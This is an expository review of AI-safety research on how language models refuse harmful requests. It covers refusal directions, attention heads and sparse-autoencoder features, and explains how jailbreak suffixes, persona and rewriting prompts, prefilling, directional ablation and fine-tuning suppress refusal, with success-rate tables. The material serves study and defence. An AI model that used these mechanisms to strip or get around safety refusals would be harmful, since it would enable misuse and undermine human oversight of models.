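Piras and colleagues found that removing several directions worked better than removing one in all eight models, but the size of the gain is uncertain. When they removed one direction from Llama 3 8B, the model gave harmful replies to only 15% of requests, whereas in the tests by Arditi and colleagues a classifier judged 85% of the replies unsafe. The two teams used different requests, different judges and different data to compute the direction. Piras and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the earlier team's figure of 22.6% for Llama 2 7B.

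The extra directions also benefited from a search guided by a judge, so comparisons within that search are more informative. In Llama 2 7B, success rose from 7.5% with two directions to 59.1% with seven. In Llama 3 8B, it was already 82.4% with two, so further directions added little. The number of directions an attacker needs to remove seems to depend heavily on the model.

Piras and colleagues found that their directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other, and they argue that searching only for perpendicular directions may miss useful ones. This is partly compatible with the finding of Wollschläger and colleagues, because a cone with perpendicular edges also contains many closely related directions. The two groups differ more in how they interpret their results. Wollschläger and colleagues infer that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, while Piras and colleagues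 describe one continuous region of activation space that a single direction covers poorly.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they can't do what the user asks or because the question is too vague to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person.

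The paper compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Random vectors with thousands of entries usually have a similarity close to 0, so two directions with a similarity of 0.5 overlap considerably but still differ. Directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for refusing vague or impossible requests.

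However, adding each direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect. The researchers used 100 requests that the model should decline and 100 that it should answer. At the chosen strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the first group and 93% of the second. The directions matched less closely in the other two models. The direction for incomplete questions made Llama 3 8B refuse only 65% of the first group and an older Qwen model only 50%, while the other directions mostly produced rates well over 90%. The chosen strengths also produced close to the maximum effect, which makes differences between directions hard to see.

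The directions had more influence on how the model refused. Directions for questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, directions for incomplete questions led it to express confusion briefly, and some safety directions led it to give moral judgements or legal warnings.

A small example shows how different directions can have the same effect. Let the first entry of an activation be a signal shared by all refusals, and let the second and third entries be specific to safety refusals and to vague questions. The two directions could then be

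d₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and d₂ = (0.71, 0, 0.71)

The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, yet adding either one raises the shared entry by 0.71. They are less interchangeable when ablated. If a vague question produces the activation (4, 0, 4), ablating d₁ leaves (2, −2, 4), which still has half of the original shared entry. This matches the paper's finding that removing a safety direction left many refusals of other kinds in place.

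The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for such a shared signal in real models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than the individual entries of an activation. For example, a feature may respond mainly to requests for illegal goods.

For each category, the researchers listed the features that were active much more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. A small core of features appeared across the categories, but many others, such as those associated with legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features also made the models refuse more, while adding random features had a much weaker effect. Two of the three models tested had suitable autoencoders.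 All three had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the same structure exists in much larger models.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse by studying requests that a model handled wrongly. They compared harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused with requests of both kinds that it handled correctly.

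Researchers measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the same request lay closer to harmless ones that the model answered. The model appears to encode harmfulness first and, a few tokens later, whether it will answer or refuse.

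Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, both measured at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. Adding this direction to the activations on harmless requests also causes refusals, so counting refusals cannot distinguish it from the refusal direction. However, the two directions differ greatly in some models, such as Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

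To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

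The refusal direction's effect on the harmful request is more revealing, because adding the direction should have made "Certainly" even more likely if it represented harm. Instead, it seems to favour negative words regardless of how the model judges the request. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the forum post about the work, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed and replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by prompting words that express refusal.

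That reply is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a model with the direction removed could still repeat a refusal sentence on request. Both results are possible if adding the direction makes negative words more likely but the model can produce those words without it.

According to the forum post, harmfulness directions also vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which is consistent with many separate detectors feeding a more general signal. Work on other languages also supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that models often complied with harmful requests in languages such as Turkish and Hindi even though a simple classifier could still detect the harm in their activations.

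### From a gate head to a refusal

If detecting harm and refusing are separate, something must connect them. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the attention heads that make this connection in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. The study covers both Chinese political censorship and refusals of harmful requests, and pairs each sensitive prompt with a similar harmless one.

According to Frank, the model first forms a signal that the content is sensitive. A "gate" head in a middle layer reads this signal and writes a vector that starts the response. Later "amplifier" heads strengthen the push towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate mostly attends to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens. The amplifiers therefore seem to boost what the gate has written instead of processing the content again.

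The first method, attribution, measures how much each head's output directly favours refusal words. Let d be the vector for typical refusal words minus the vector for the first word of an ordinary answer, and let x_h be what head h adds to the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, the score is

A_h = d · x_h on the sensitive prompt − d · x_h on the harmless prompt

This identifies heads that carry the final signal but misses heads that act through other heads. For example, the gate in Qwen3-8B ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads and contributed less than 1% of the total.

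Frank therefore tested the effect of changing heads. He first weakened the detection direction inside individual heads to narrow down the candidates, then used activation interchange, which swaps one head's activations between the two prompts. The measure is ℓ, the average negative log-probability of the words in the harmless prompt's normal answer. A higher ℓ means that answer has become less likely.

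Suppose ℓ is 5 on the sensitive prompt and 1 on the harmless one, a gap of 4. If putting the head's harmless activation into the sensitive run lowers ℓ to 4.9, the head accounts for 0.1 / 4 = 2.5% of the gap, which Frank calls its necessity. If putting its sensitive activation into the harmless run raises ℓ to 1.04, its sufficiency is 0.04 / 4 = 1%. A head that scores on both measures may help start the process, while one with necessity but little sufficiency is more likely to be an amplifier.

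The real effects were about this size. The gate had a necessity of 1.1% and a sufficiency of 0.3% in Qwen3-8B, 3.4% and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, and 8.5% and 1.3% in Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen3-8B, none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as strong a combined score. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small for this head alone to decide the response.

The last internal test, knockout, sets the gate's output to zero and repeats the attribution for later heads. If their contributions shrink, they depend on the gate. Contributions shrank for five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B. In a small check on Qwen3-8B, removing the gate reduced later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for removing random heads at similar depths.

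Attention heads are only part of the mechanism, since MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct signal in Qwen3-8B on varied prompts. Frank did not break that share down further. The Qwen results also concern political questions, of which the model refused only 9 in 120 outright, so they are better evidence about how an internal signal travels than about actual refusals.

To see whether the circuit controls what a model writes, Frank removed heads from Phi-4-mini and gave it harmful requests. In a first test with automatic scoring, the model refused all 30 requests both normally and without the gate. After an intervention on 26 heads across several layers, it refused 18. In a later test, human raters who didn't know which heads were missing scored 33 replies for each condition.

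| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 14 of 33 |

Removing ten well-chosen heads across layers had a large effect, while removing heads from a single layer had little or no detectable effect. The difference between removing ten heads and removing 26 could be due to chance. The raters recorded only whether the model refused, so the figures don't show how many of the other replies were useful or harmful. In Gemma 2 2B, removing all the selected groups of heads at once reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, even though the internal tests had shown the same kind of dependence in that model.

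Other studies suggest that this resilience is common. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 of the heads most associated with safety changed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of heads in reasoning models that instead work against refusal, so whether a model refuses depends on the balance between opposing contributions.

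Models may also have backup features for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of sparse-autoencoder features whose removal stops a refusal. They found some refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. Removing one feature at a time would make each of these backups look unimportant.

### Evidence from a closed model

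Nearly all of this work uses small open-weight models, but Anthropic's researchers have used a method called circuit tracing to study refusal in a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. Researchers build a replacement model in which more interpretable components imitate the original's MLPs. They then trace how the replacement's features affect one another on a particular prompt, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph.

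In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which activate features for refusing. The specific features respond to dangerous subjects in any kind of text, while the general ones are active mainly in conversations. This fits Arditi and colleagues' suggestion that safety training connects refusal to what the model has already learned. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features, loosely grouped by meaning, regularly influenced refusal, which is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal.

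The same model uses a different mechanism to decline questions it can't answer. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people or subjects suppress them. This is further evidence that a model's refusals don't all begin in the same place. But the graphs don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens, so they can't show whether Claude has a gate head like the ones Frank describes.

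### Why a shared signal is easier to disrupt

The contrast between removing a direction and removing a head follows from the way components add their outputs to the residual stream. If x₀ is the starting activation and w₁ to wₙ are the vectors that components add to it, the component along the refusal direction is

r̂ · x = r̂ · x₀ + r̂ · w₁ + … + r̂ · wₙ

Suppose x₀ contributes nothing, 30 components each contribute 0.2, and the model refuses when the total is above 3. The total is normally 6, so removing one component lowers it to 5.8 and the model still refuses. An attacker would have to find and remove 15 components to bring the total to 3, and more if backups became active. Directional ablation sets the total to 0, and the attacker doesn't need to know which components contributed.

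Removing a component that contributes to refusal, such as an attention head, also removes any other functions it has, so removing dozens of heads could damage unrelated behavior. Directional ablation instead removes only what each component writes along one direction.

The advantage depends on the components sharing a signal. Ablating r̂ at every layer removes the contribution of backup components that write along r̂, but not of those that write along another direction that can also cause refusal. Components of the second kind would explain why removing a second direction made such a difference in Llama 3 8B, and why Llama 2 7B kept refusing many requests until Piras and colleagues had removed several directions.

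## Whether prompt jailbreaks disable the same mechanism

Directional ablation lowers the component along the refusal direction by altering the model. A prompt jailbreak leaves the model alone, but its wording could lower the same component. If so, the two kinds of attack are one attack by two routes. The argument for this view has two premises:

1. Successful jailbreak prompts lower the refusal component.
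2. Lowering the refusal component is what makes the model comply.

The conclusion is that a defence against one kind of attack should help against the other.

Suppose a model refuses when the component it produces at the end of a prompt is above 3. A plain harmful request gives 5, and harmless requests give about 0.7. If a jailbreak prompt lowers the component to 1, and altering the model lowers it to 0 on the plain harmful request, the model complies in both cases because the component is below 3.

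The ablation experiments show that lowering the component is enough to produce compliance, which supports part of the second premise. They do not show that every successful jailbreak prompt works this way. The conclusion also does not follow from the two premises alone, because a defence that stops prompts from lowering the component may do nothing against someone who can set it directly.

### How a suffix lowers the refusal component

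Arditi and colleagues tested the first premise on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their study, with one adversarial suffix of the kind GCG produces. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refuses, each one unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes were a control, since any added text might disturb the model, and 128 harmless requests served as a baseline.

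The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the harmful requests, with or without random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

They then examined the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction. A head's contribution is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to:

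contribution = Σⱼ aⱼ (r̂ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives and vⱼ is the vector that the head would copy from it. Suppose r̂ · v is 2 for every token of the request and 0 for every token of the suffix. A head that gives the request 80% of its attention contributes 1.6, and one that gives it 20% contributes 0.4. In Qwen 1.8B, the adversarial suffix drew these heads' attention away from the request, and their contributions fell sharply. Random suffixes had much less effect.

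Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers only one small model and one suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports the explanation, reporting that such suffixes take over attention and suppress the model's representation of the instruction.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tested the second premise by imitating what attacks do inside a model. They collected successful attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, made with GCG, PAIR and other methods, and identified about 20 attention heads in each model that contribute less to refusal during an attack. They then gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal.

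Pushing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95% in Llama 3 8B and 82% in Llama 2 7B. Pushing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%, respectively. Lowering the refusal signal in the places where jailbreaks lower it is therefore enough to cause compliance. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way. Their sample was small, because only 378 of roughly 10,000 attack prompts met their criteria for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

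These figures seem to conflict with *Attention Is Where You Attack*, in which removing up to 20 safety-related heads hardly changed refusal. But removing a head sets its contribution to zero, while Yin and colleagues added a push in the opposite direction, which could also cancel what other heads contributed.

### Whether different jailbreaks have a common effect

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models of the time. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector:

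v = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

Each pair of activations came from the same harmful request, at the last token of the instruction. Most of the vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 with each other, even when the prompts had little in common.

The researchers then subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model ran on jailbreaks that had succeeded. Vectors from one type of jailbreak also stopped other types. Average success fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector in every model, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left average success between 57% and 71%. In the reverse test, plain harmful requests succeeded 27% to 93% of the time when a jailbreak vector was added, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

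A toy example shows how subtracting one jailbreak's vector could reverse another jailbreak. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the refusal component, and a plain harmful request produces (5, 0, 0). Jailbreak A adds the vector (−3, 3, 0) and jailbreak B adds (−3, 0, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Under B, the activation is (2, 0, 3) and the model complies. Subtracting A's vector gives (5, −3, 3), which restores the refusal component even though A and B differ in the other entries.

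The transfer between types is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. If B had worked in some other way and left the refusal component at 5, subtracting A's vector would still have raised it to 8, and that increase might also have stopped the attack. The similarity between the vectors makes a common effect more likely, but does not show that this effect explains why each attack succeeds.

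Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks lower perceived harmfulness. Most of the effective jailbreaks made the model's activations less similar to a harmfulness direction, although the drop was small in one model. The size of the drop did not correspond to the success rate. A prompt that cast Qwen 14B as an evil confidant succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small drop, while prompts that placed the request among writing tasks caused larger drops and succeeded less often. The harmfulness direction may partly measure refusal, because it was computed at a token where activations also reflect the decision to refuse. A direction computed from activations averaged over the whole instruction gave similar but mostly weaker results.

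Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, on five open models. They then trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods that appeared in the training data, and more than 80% in three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except in a Mistral model with little safety training. The researchers infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

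Both sets of results can be correct. In the toy example, a probe trained on jailbreak A could learn to rely on the second entry, which is specific to A, and would then fail on B even though both jailbreaks lower the first entry. A probe uses whatever helps it predict, including signs of a familiar template. Ball and colleagues instead changed the activations and tested the effect. Some attacks also succeeded so rarely that the probes had few examples to learn from. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best method worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300. Kirch and colleagues accept that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

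### A refusal signal that persists earlier in the prompt

The refusal component at the last token is the end of a longer process. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, using pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless run, a few layers and one token position at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless prompt.

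Across 40 pairs, copying worked best in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect then weakened and partly recovered at the last token. In a larger test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying just after the harmful word caused refusal in more than 60% of cases at its peak, compared with about 30% at the last token. Hu and colleagues call this pattern across layers and tokens the refusal trajectory.

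A suffix cannot erase the earlier part of this trajectory. In these models, the activation at position i depends only on the tokens up to that position:

hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ)

Text after the request therefore doesn't change the request's own activations. The suffix can only stop later tokens from picking up the signal, which fits the shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw.

This guarantee does not cover jailbreaks that put text before the request or rewrite it. Hu and colleagues infer that the pattern often persists under these attacks, since a detector trained without them still recognised them. This evidence is indirect, because the detector could have learned other signs of harmful content. Yin and colleagues measured the signal more directly. In the middle layers, the average strength of the heads' activity along the refusal direction was lower under successful attacks than for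 plain harmful requests, by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3. Their average ignores sign, however, so some of the remaining activity may have worked against refusal.

An earlier signal can persist without contradicting the first premise, as long as the premise concerns the end of the prompt. A suffix leaves the signal at the request intact but stops it from affecting the reply, whereas full directional ablation erases the component at every token and layer. A defence that recovers the earlier signal could therefore stop the suffix and still fail against ablation.

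### When the model may answer only with a letter

Some prompts might prevent refusal without lowering the refusal component. An instruction to answer with a single letter is a good candidate, because it leaves no room for an apology. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and added an open-ended version of each question.

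The models almost never refused the questions in multiple-choice form, even those they usually refused in open-ended form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal component was lower too. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was between 0.11 and 0.12 for questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, but about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of a harmless control. The experiment therefore gives no example of refusal disappearing while the component stays high, and in this model it supports the first premise. The result for Qwen3 8B is inconclusive because the similarities were near zero in both formats and the samples of refused questions were small.

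The format instruction mattered more than the options. Given only the question and its options, Llama had a probability of about 0.5 of beginning with "I", its usual first word in a refusal. Adding the instruction to give only a letter reduced this to about 0.05.

Epifantsev and colleagues also found signs that the letter and the refusal compete directly. Disabling the ten heads that most favoured answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect, and the effect did not appear in Qwen.

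These heads come after the layer where the researchers measured the refusal component, so they cannot have caused its drop. In Llama, the letter instruction seems to weaken the refusal signal first and then, in later layers, make a different first word more likely. Restoring the component while keeping the instruction would show whether the later effect can prevent refusal by itself.

### Which jailbreaks share the mechanism

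Models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can lower either one or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both representations during successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B. The jailbreaks were DAN, which is a persona prompt, PAIR, which rewrites requests, and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. The paper also measured both representations over the first 32 tokens of the reply.

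| Prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten request (PAIR) | Low | High | High |
| Disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona prompts fit the shared-mechanism argument well. The model still represents the request as harmful, but the refusal component is low, much as it is after directional ablation. Adversarial suffixes also fit, as does the single-letter instruction, at least in Llama 3.1 8B.

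PAIR and CodeAttack instead hide the harm from the model. PAIR is the clearest exception to the first premise, because the model complied even though the refusal component was high. Chua and colleagues made this comparison in a late layer, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. The two directions overlap much more in the middle layers, so a rewritten request might lower both there. An expert's case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025) also found that several attacks shared one path while rewritten instructions took another, though this is weak evidence.

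CodeAttack does lower the refusal component, but probably because the model detects nothing to refuse. Harmless requests have a low component for the same reason. Encoded text that a model cannot identify as harmful would have a similar effect, and Hu and colleagues warn that such text may never start the refusal trajectory.

A prefilled reply acts after the refusal decision. The forced words come after the whole prompt, so they cannot change the refusal component at the prompt's last token. The model can have a strong refusal signal at that token and still continue the agreeable opening. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes prefilling as usually disabling refusal, but any such effect must begin at the forced words.

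Many-shot jailbreaks show the model a long transcript of earlier compliance, which the same paper describes as establishing a pattern that overrides refusal. These attacks are harder to classify because the transcript comes before the request and could also lower the refusal component in advance.

### Whether one defence helps against both

Chua and colleagues' defence, HARC, tests the argument's conclusion. They fine-tuned models so that harmful content activates the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of PAIR from 47% to 6% and that of persuasively rewritten requests from 66% to 1%. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%, which makes sense if the model barely registers the harm in those prompts, leaving little for the training to connect to refusal.

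Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke the protection, so it did not hold against attackers who could change the weights. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the defence altering only a small part of activation space, which makes it easier to undo than broader changes. Fine-tuning can remove the link between harmfulness and refusal that a prompt-based attack has to get past.

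## Reliability: how often each kind of attack works

The 47% success rate that Chua and colleagues report for PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B depends on which requests they used, how they judged the replies and how many tries they allowed. These choices differ so much between studies that an attack with a reported rate of 40% can be as reliable as one with a reported rate of 90%.

### What a success rate measures

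Let pᵢ be the probability that one try of an attack on request i produces an answer that is both harmful and useful. The average success rate over n requests is

S₁ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the attacker makes k independent tries and keeps the best answer, request i succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose attack A works 40% of the time on every request, while attack B always works on 40 requests out of 100 and never on the other 60. Both average 40%. With five independent tries per request, A reaches 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% and B stays at 40%. Neither is reliable in the strict sense, which requires the success probability pᵢ to be high for nearly every request.

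The standard "harmful and useful" is also stricter than "not refused". Jenny and colleagues sort replies into refusals, vague or unrelated answers, and actionable answers, and count only the last group as successes. When they used a language model to sort the replies, it identified refusals well but often labelled vague answers as actionable.

*JailMeter* (2026) re-judged 11 prompt jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave a concrete and complete answer to the original request. The jailbreaks succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models lost track of complicated prompts and gave incoherent answers. A low success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability as well as its refusals.

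### The HarmBench comparison of 2024

Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with prompt jailbreaks on 159 HarmBench requests, using the benchmark's own classifier to judge success. The edited model gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most probable next token. All the models date from 2023. The table shows success rates in percent, using each model's default system prompt except in the third column.

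| Model | Weight edit | Weight edit, no system prompt | GCG suffix shared by all requests | GCG suffix for each request | PAIR | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 20.0 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 5.5 | 36.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 9.5 |
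| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | – | 54.5 | 8.5 |

In the two smaller Qwen models, a single edit for all requests worked as well as suffixes that a computer search had tailored to each request, but in the Llama 2 models it worked less well. A suffix shared by all requests is the closest counterpart to an edit, and its success rate was within nine points of the edit's in every model with both figures.

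The system prompt greatly affected the attack's success rate on Llama 2 but had little effect on Qwen. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, so Arditi and colleagues first suspected that the wording explained the difference. But when they gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, success rates did not change significantly. Across 12 different system prompts, the attack's success rate averaged 30.0% on the edited Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on the edited Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. A model may still follow a written instruction to be careful after its refusal direction has been removed.

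The two Llama 2 figures therefore apply to different attackers. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can delete the system prompt, so 79.9% is the relevant rate. An insider who alters a hosted model may have to leave the service's system prompt in place, so 22.6% is the better guide.

The 79.9% can't be fairly compared with GCG's 34.5%, because GCG was tested with the system prompt in place. The 79.9% also reflects both the edit and the removal of the system prompt. Removing the prompt probably explains little of it, since the unedited models refused nearly all harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test, where the chat templates contained no system prompt.

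### Fine-tuning against the best prompt attack

Che and colleagues tried 11 attacks in two experiments, one on models trained to refuse and one on models trained to forget. Five attacks changed the input: GCG, two other automated searches for token strings, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. Six tampered with the model. One perturbed its embeddings, one perturbed later activations, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it in different ways. None used directional ablation. Each attack had to work for any request without being tailored to it.

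The refusal experiment used nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. It tested two kinds of fine-tuning on harmful examples and five prompt attacks. In all eight refusing versions, the better kind of fine-tuning produced more harmful compliance than the best prompt attack. It did not in the ninth version, which had little refusal left to remove.

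Che and colleagues call fine-tuning a conservative way to estimate how vulnerable a model is to prompts nobody has tried yet. For example, if fine-tuning makes a model comply with 60% of harmful requests, a new prompt attack will probably succeed on no more than 60%. The estimate was less reliable for Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. Tampering attacks tended to succeed more often on the models where Cascade did, but they did not generally exceed its success rate. With only nine models, the researchers found no clear correlation between the success rates of tampering and those of the five single-turn prompt attacks.

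The other experiment measured knowledge instead of refusal. It used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget dangerous biology, and success meant an increase in accuracy on WMDP multiple-choice questions. The better kind of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

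Tampering attacks can work far better than prompt attacks. One forgetting method lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

In the forgetting experiment, three principal components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which is the paper's best-known statistic. A principal component is a pattern in how several quantities vary together. Suppose that whenever one model is 10 points more vulnerable than another to attack A, it is also 20 points more vulnerable to B and 5 points more to C. A single component, (10, 20, 5), then describes every difference between the models. Because three components describe most of the variation across 11 attacks, Che and colleagues infer that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

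The corresponding figure for the refusal experiment was 96%. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because the differences between nine models can have at most eight components.

In the forgetting experiment, the success rates of different prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. The success rates of tampering attacks correlated less, both with each other and with those of prompt attacks. This suggests that the mechanisms only partly overlap, much as the activation studies found for refusal.

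### Higher rates for internal attacks in 2026

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, report the highest success rates for a weight edit. They argue that the usual direction, computed from harmful and unrelated harmless requests, mixes refusal with subject matter, so they compare refused requests with jailbroken versions of the same requests. They then use a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that change from those that stay the same.

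The name comes from causal inference, where front-door adjustment estimates an effect despite a hidden factor that influences both cause and outcome. Here the hidden factor is the model's safety mechanism. Zhou and colleagues use the idea to motivate their choice of direction, but they only approximate the calculation.

They tested the edit on HarmBench with default system prompts, alongside the plain weight edit of Arditi and colleagues and several prompt attacks.

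| Model | Plain weight edit | Front-door edit | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 99.4% | 15.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 99.1% | 32.5% | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 99.7% | 69.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 99.6% | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| Average | 38.2% | 99.45% | 47.7% | 36.4% |

Using only the matched requests raised the plain edit's average from 38.2% to 48.5%, and using only the autoencoder raised it to 60.5%. The rest of the increase came from combining them. The front-door edit worked with the system prompt still in place, so if these results hold up, Llama 2's earlier resistance was mostly due to a poorly chosen direction. Piras and colleagues' better results from removing several directions also support this explanation.

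The score includes the 100 requests that the researchers used to find the direction. This would normally be a serious flaw, but the overlap cannot explain a result this high. Assuming the test covered all 510 HarmBench requests, the edit must have succeeded on about 99.3% of the other 410 even if it succeeded on all 100 used to find the direction.

The judge is a greater concern because HarmBench's classifier counts replies that attempt to comply, without checking whether the instructions would work. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights are unlikely to give competent answers to nearly every request about hacking or chemical weapons, so the 99% figure is better evidence that they attempt to comply than that their answers are useful.

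*Activation Surgery* used a stricter standard on a newer model, Llama 4 Scout from 2025. Jenny and colleagues took 520 requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, and wrote a similar harmless prompt for each. They generated answers under 32 settings of the attack. After an automatic filter and a ranking, they read the top three answers themselves and counted a success if at least one was actionable.

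| Type of request | Number | No attack | Activation Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, chemical agents and murder | 58 | 0.0% | 24.1% |
| Cyberattacks and bypassing security | 236 | 8.0% | 39.8% |
| Misinformation and discrimination | 226 | 8.0% | 27.9% |
| All | 520 | 7.1% | 32.8% |

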